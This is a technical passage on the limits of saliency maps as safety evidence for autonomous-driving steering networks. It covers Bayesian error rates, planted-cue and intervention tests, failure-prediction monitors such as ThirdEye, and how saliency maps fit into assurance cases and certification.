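When a manufacturer replaces a car's driving network, the old network's saliency maps are not evidence about the new one. Müller and colleagues warn against reusing one model's explanations for another, however similar their performance. Their evidence comes from tabular and text data, but the same problem could arise in a car. In the lane example, an update could replace the first network with the second without changing the average steering error, but the car would then have trouble with worn right lines instead of worn left ones.

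A test set built around the old network's maps might contain many worn left lines and few worn right ones. Engineers should therefore keep a fixed set of recorded scenes and remove each plausible cue from them one at a time, including cues that the old network ignored. After every update, they can repeat the removals, recompute the maps with sampling settings checked for the new network, and compare the changes with the noise floor.

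Continuing to train the old network rather than starting from scratch may preserve more of its learned behavior, but this needs checking too. In Park and colleagues' experiment, one further pass through texture-rich data made networks rely on a cue they had mostly not used before.

Even when a map changes in the expected direction, the update may have failed. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) compared several ways of adapting steering networks from American roads to left-hand traffic. One network's average map seemed to show strong adaptation, but the network steered poorly.

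Developers can also change the maps deliberately. According to *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024), the driving model CIL++ produces activation maps that people can't interpret even when it drives perfectly. Training it to attend to vehicles, pedestrians, signs and lane markings made the maps intuitive. Engineers would have to remove the same objects before and after this extra training and compare the changes in driving to find out whether the model also relies more on those objects.

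## How much can a tested saliency map support a safety claim?

Engineers can treat a saliency map as a measuring instrument with error rates, much as doctors treat a blood test. Let s be the probability that the map highlights a cue when the network uses it, and f the probability that it highlights the cue when the network doesn't. Let π be the probability that the network uses the cue, as judged before anyone looks at the map. After a highlight, Bayes' theorem gives

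$$P(\text{used}\mid\text{highlight})=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose half of the steering networks of some design use the lane line, and a saliency map highlights the line for 90% of those that use it and 60% of those that ignore it. Among 200 networks, the map would produce 90 correct highlights and 60 false ones, so a highlight would raise the probability that a network uses the line from 0.5 to only 0.6. If the map highlighted the line for just 10% of the networks that ignore it, there would be only 10 false highlights, and the probability would rise to 0.9.

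The result also depends on the starting probability. If 2% of networks rely on roadside billboards, a highlighted billboard raises the probability that this network does to only 16%, even with the better of the two maps. That is reason enough to investigate, but the network probably doesn't use the billboard.

Looking at more frames may add little evidence, because a saliency method can repeat the same mistake in each one. With the worse map, a highlight is 1.5 times as likely when the network uses the line as when it doesn't. Ten independent highlights would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times and raise the probability that the network uses the line to 0.98. But if the method highlights the line because of its sharp edges, it will do so in all ten frames whether or not the network uses the line, and the probability stays at about 0.6.

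### Estimating the error rates

A planted-cue test can estimate both rates once the experimenter fixes a rule for what counts as a highlight, such as twice the cue's share of the image area. The experimenter then estimates s as the share of highlights among networks that use the cue, and f as the share among networks that ignore it. This requires many networks of each kind. Safaei and colleagues' patch test separated its two copies in all 60 frames. But it used only one network of each kind, so it can't show how the rates vary between trained networks.

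Randomisation tests can't supply these numbers, because nobody knows which cues the randomised network uses. If a method fails completely, drawing the same map whatever the weights, then s equals f and a highlight leaves the probability at 0.5. But a map of random numbers generated from the weights passes the test, even though s also equals f for that map.

Error rates measured on planted cues may not hold for ordinary ones. Chaszczewicz warns that results on data with a known correct explanation don't necessarily generalise to the real dataset. A bright patch that fully determines the steering is probably easier to detect than a kerb that contributes a third of it, so the measured s is probably too high for the kerb. The planted cues should therefore resemble the real ones in size, contrast, position and influence on the output.

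### From one decision to a safe car

The claim "This network used the lane line in this scene" covers only one network version, one output and one frame. A saliency map with known error rates makes the claim more or less probable. An engineer can also test it directly by painting out the line in that frame and checking whether the steering changes by more than the noise floor.

The claim "This network uses no forbidden cue" is much harder to support, because it covers every scene the car may encounter. Forbidden cues might include billboards, the car's own shadow and dashboard lights. The engineer needs a written list of cues, interventions on each cue in many scenes, and an upper limit on how often a cue could matter without the tests showing it. If removing billboards doesn't change the network's output in any of 300 independent scenes, the engineer can be 95% confident that billboards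 matter in less than 1% of scenes of that kind. This limit doesn't apply to other kinds of scene or to unlisted cues.

It is tempting to support this claim with maps in which the forbidden cues stay dark. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a missing highlight would indeed lower the probability that the network uses a cue from 0.5 to 0.1. But if the method detects only 30% of the cues in use, the probability falls only to 0.44:

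$$\frac{0.5\times0.7}{0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.9}\approx0.44$$

A saliency method can easily miss a cue that the network uses. Gradient-based methods can miss one when the network already brakes as hard as it can, because the gradient is then zero. Other cues have no particular place in the image. *Driving the Wrong Way* lists hue, lighting and weather among the things a heat map displays badly, along with the car's own speed and other inputs that don't come from the camera.

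A network can also respond to the absence of an object. The planner GTRS, which that paper examines, has a separate output for obeying traffic lights, and this output is highest when the scene contains no traffic light. A high score means that the network has found no sign of a violation, so a saliency map has nothing to mark. Attribution methods work best on strong activations, so the paper suggests that future planners score violations instead.

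A missing highlight may also have two explanations. In some scenes, the maps in *Attentional Bottleneck* did not highlight cues that should have mattered, for example when a car should look both ways before turning right. Either the network had not learned to do this, which would be a driving fault, or the map failed to explain what the network did.

Low saliency is more convincing evidence that a model does not use an input when removing that input also has no effect. For another planner, iPad, *Driving the Wrong Way* found no measurable gradient from the output to the rear camera, and removing that camera's images left the planner's internal features unchanged. This is good evidence that iPad does not use the rear camera, at least on the recordings tested.

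A claim that a network is safe needs evidence about its driving, such as collision rates, behaviour in rare and dangerous situations, and responses to sensor faults. Even a perfect saliency map can't replace this evidence, because a network can use the right object and still do the wrong thing, as the pedestrian removals in the Check-Up showed. Atakishiyev and colleagues separate whether an action is correct from whether its explanation is correct, which gives four combinations. If a car drives through a red light because its network ignores traffic lights, a map that doesn't highlight the light correctly explains an unsafe action.

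### Predicting failures from maps

A saliency map could still be useful for safety if it helped predict a driving network's mistakes. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) tested this with PilotNet in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, using 54,000 training samples from one front camera. They trained PilotNet only weakly, so that it would make enough mistakes for a second network to learn from, and computed a VisualBackProp map for each frame. The second network had the same design and started from PilotNet's convolutional layers. They trained it to predict PilotNet's steering error from the map alone and, for comparison, trained another version on the camera images.

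They counted a steering-wheel error above five degrees as unsafe and measured how many unsafe frames each predictor caught:

| Steering-wheel angle | Caught from saliency maps | Caught from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30° to 60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60° to 90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped most on gentle curves and not at all on the sharpest turns. But Mohseni and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, so the 42% and 18% can't show which predictor is better. A predictor that raised the alarm on every frame would catch 100%, and the one that caught 42% may have done better only because it raised more alarms.

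The result doesn't show that the maps are faithful either. VisualBackProp ignores the fully connected layers that compute the steering, so the predictor can't have learned from the maps how PilotNet uses what it detects. It may have learned that PilotNet steers badly when its convolutional layers respond to little of the road. This would be useful for a warning system even if the maps were wrong about what caused each steering command.

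In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) also measured false alarms. They used SmoothGrad maps of DAVE-2, another Nvidia steering network, in a simulator. ThirdEye reduces each map to one number and raises an alarm when that number exceeds a threshold, set to allow 5% false alarms in normal driving. The test included 349 failures, about a third from unfamiliar weather or light and the rest from networks with deliberately introduced faults. With the best setting, ThirdEye caught 99% of failures up to three seconds ahead, and 44% of its alarms were correct. SelfOracle, a monitor that checks only whether the camera images look familiar, caught 86%, and 31% of its alarms were correct.

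One of ThirdEye's two best scores is the average change in pixel values from one map to the next. As the formula is written, increases and decreases cancel, so the score equals the change in the map's average brightness:

$$\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(h_{t,i}-h_{t-1,i}\big)=\bar h_t-\bar h_{t-1}$$

Here h_{t,i} is the score of pixel i at time t, and D is the number of scores in the map. If the highlight moved from the lane line to the trees but its total stayed the same, this measure would be zero. ThirdEye's success with this measure therefore depends on how strongly the steering responds to the image as a whole, and is not evidence that the maps highlight the right places.

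A later comparison was less favourable. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tested ThirdEye on 265 failures from the same sets of simulations but timed the warnings differently. In extreme weather ThirdEye caught 94% of failures, but only 19% of its alarms were correct. In moderate weather the figures were 75% and 12%. The paper also tested an ensemble of 50 copies of DAVE-2, trained from different random starts, which raised an alarm when the copies' steering commands disagreed. The ensemble caught every failure in extreme weather without a false alarm, and 90% in moderate weather with 91% of alarms correct. Its stricter alarm threshold partly explains why it had fewer false alarms, but not why it also missed fewer failures, since a stricter threshold makes misses more likely.

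Newer monitors use a planner's internal activations instead of a saliency map. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, predicted failures of the planner DriveTransformer two seconds ahead. Their monitor had an area under the ROC curve of 0.833 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.715 for a monitor based on how consistent the plans were over time.

That still doesn't show that looking inside the network is necessary. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) tested monitors that predict large trajectory errors by the planner VAD. A monitor of VAD's internal activations scored 0.868, but one that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned trajectory scored 0.924. Advani proposes testing how much internal access adds to such a baseline, and saliency monitors should be tested the same way. Mohseni and colleagues compared saliency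 maps only with camera images, and the steering command may already predict many errors, since PilotNet was least accurate on sharp turns.

### Maps in an assurance case

Manufacturers present their safety evidence in an assurance case. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) defines this as a structured, auditable collection of arguments, supported by evidence, that a system meets requirements such as safety. Researchers have built such cases for learned pedestrian detection, trajectory prediction and emergency braking. In *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey by carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) expect a complete argument to combine many methods, because most methods address only one weakness of a network. On this view, a saliency map can be one item of evidence among many.

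Safety standards give some support for using saliency maps as evidence. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports that ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking down, recommends analysing whether a network's decisions rest on relevant data or on artefacts. Engineers can include this analysis among the pass/fail criteria for validation, but a pass is weak evidence if the saliency maps used in the analysis have a high false-highlight rate.

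Fresz and colleagues also interviewed 15 experts on explainable AI and certification in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Many had found errors and biases during development by using explanations, but the experts disagreed about the role of explanations in certification. Some expected it to be minor, because performance thresholds already exist or the methods aren't robust enough. Others wanted to include explanations as "a small piece of evidence" alongside testing and formal verification. Two interviewees pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but have no process for checking whether the evidence is correct. With saliency maps, a manufacturer could submit wrong evidence in good faith, and published error rates would give certifiers something to check.

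Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia are stricter about what a map can prove. In *Output Type Before Quality*, they derive 19 criteria from three ISO publications and a guide to assuring machine learning, covering seven stages from identifying hazards to investigating accidents. By their scoring, Grad-CAM satisfies two criteria, partly satisfies three and fails 14, and they consider it admissible only for verifying a finished model. For example, they take the standards to require a chain from cause to hazardous behaviour when engineers identify hazards, and a heat map doesn't contain one. They accept methods like Grad-CAM as supporting evidence or as a way to find candidates for investigation, but not as the main causal evidence.

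Their distinction is useful, although they did the scoring themselves and couldn't run Grad-CAM on the model they tested. The distinction also fits some saliency methods badly. Occlusion scores, for example, measure the effects of interventions on the network, but they don't show what would happen on the road, where the car's actions change what the camera records next.

Atakishiyev and colleagues are more optimistic, and think explanations can help with debugging, monitoring, regulatory approval and accident investigation. They discuss a case in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl and nobody sees it. An accurate log of the car's actions and explanations could help investigators find out whether the car detected her and why it didn't stop. If the log contained saliency maps, investigators would need to know the maps' error rates. Without those rates, a dark area around the girl would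 be weak evidence that the network ignored her. Atakishiyev and colleagues also say that the problem of how to convey confidence in explanations is largely unexplored.

### Do interventions make the map unnecessary?

Engineers may not need a saliency map if they have to confirm every highlight by intervention. An experiment by Priyadershi and colleagues gives this view some support. They applied seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog, darkness and motion blur, to 1,996 recorded driving clips and compared a driving model's trajectories with and without them. They found an effect for all seven by direct comparison, but for only three using a causal graph fitted to the data. They also used SHAP to rank possible causes in cases where the trajectory changed but the model's stated reasoning did not. The actual disturbance was among the top five in 52.9% of these cases.

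SHAP explained a separate model that predicted the size of the trajectory change from a table of clip features, so the SHAP figure isn't an error rate for saliency maps. That model accounted for only about 12% of the variation. The comparison with the causal graph is also a little unfair, because the graph was used to find the disturbances' effects among many variables. But when an engineer can name and apply a disturbance, measuring its effect directly is clearly better.

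The map is more useful when there are too many candidates to test. Suppose a scene type contains 200 possible cues, of which the network uses four. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the map highlights about 23 cues, including 3.6 of the four on average. The engineer can then run 23 interventions instead of 200, but will miss an average of four used cues in every ten such searches. With f = 0.6, the map highlights about 121 cues and saves much less work. For a planner like PlanT, deleting each object in turn takes so little work that the map is unnecessary.

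*Driving the Wrong Way* uses a fast gradient-based score to shortlist internal features of the GTRS planner, then replaces each one with its average value and measures the effect on the output. Suppressing three features chosen through this analysis raised the driving score from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the original planner. The score for progress along the route fell from 0.64 to 0.54, so part of the gain came from more cautious driving. The attribution scores helped to find the features, but the evidence that suppressing them improves driving comes from the intervention.

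### What a test report should contain

A reader can use a saliency test as evidence only if the report makes clear what the engineers tested and how often the method was wrong. The following invented report concerns a map of lane-line use:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Network version | Identifier of the exact weights, with the training data and date; a retrained network needs a new report |
| Explained output | Steering angle for the current frame, left positive |
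| Method settings | SmoothGrad, 20 copies, noise at 20% of the brightness range; a highlight is at least twice the cue's share of the area |
| Noise floor | Steering varies by up to 0.3° when nothing relevant changes; repeated maps of one frame correlate at 0.95 |
| Error rates | Highlighted in 27 of 30 networks that used the planted line and in 3 of 30 that ignored it |
| Scene types | Dry motorways by day; no junctions, rain or night driving |

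The SmoothGrad settings are those Stocco and colleagues report for ThirdEye. The error rates should appear as counts, because rates estimated from 30 networks of each kind are quite uncertain. The 95% interval is about 73% to 98% for 27 out of 30, and about 2% to 27% for 3 out of 30. If the true rates were at the unfavourable ends, 73% and 27%, a highlight would raise a probability of 0.5 to only about 0.73, instead of 0.9.

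Each scene type also needs its own error rates. Suppose the map highlights the line for 90% of the networks that use it, in every scene type, but also for 10% of the networks that ignore it on motorways and 60% at junctions. Averaged over equal numbers of motorway and junction scenes, the false-highlight rate is 35%, so a highlight appears to raise the probability that a network uses the line from 0.5 to 0.72. The correct probability is 0.9 on motorways and 0.6 at junctions.
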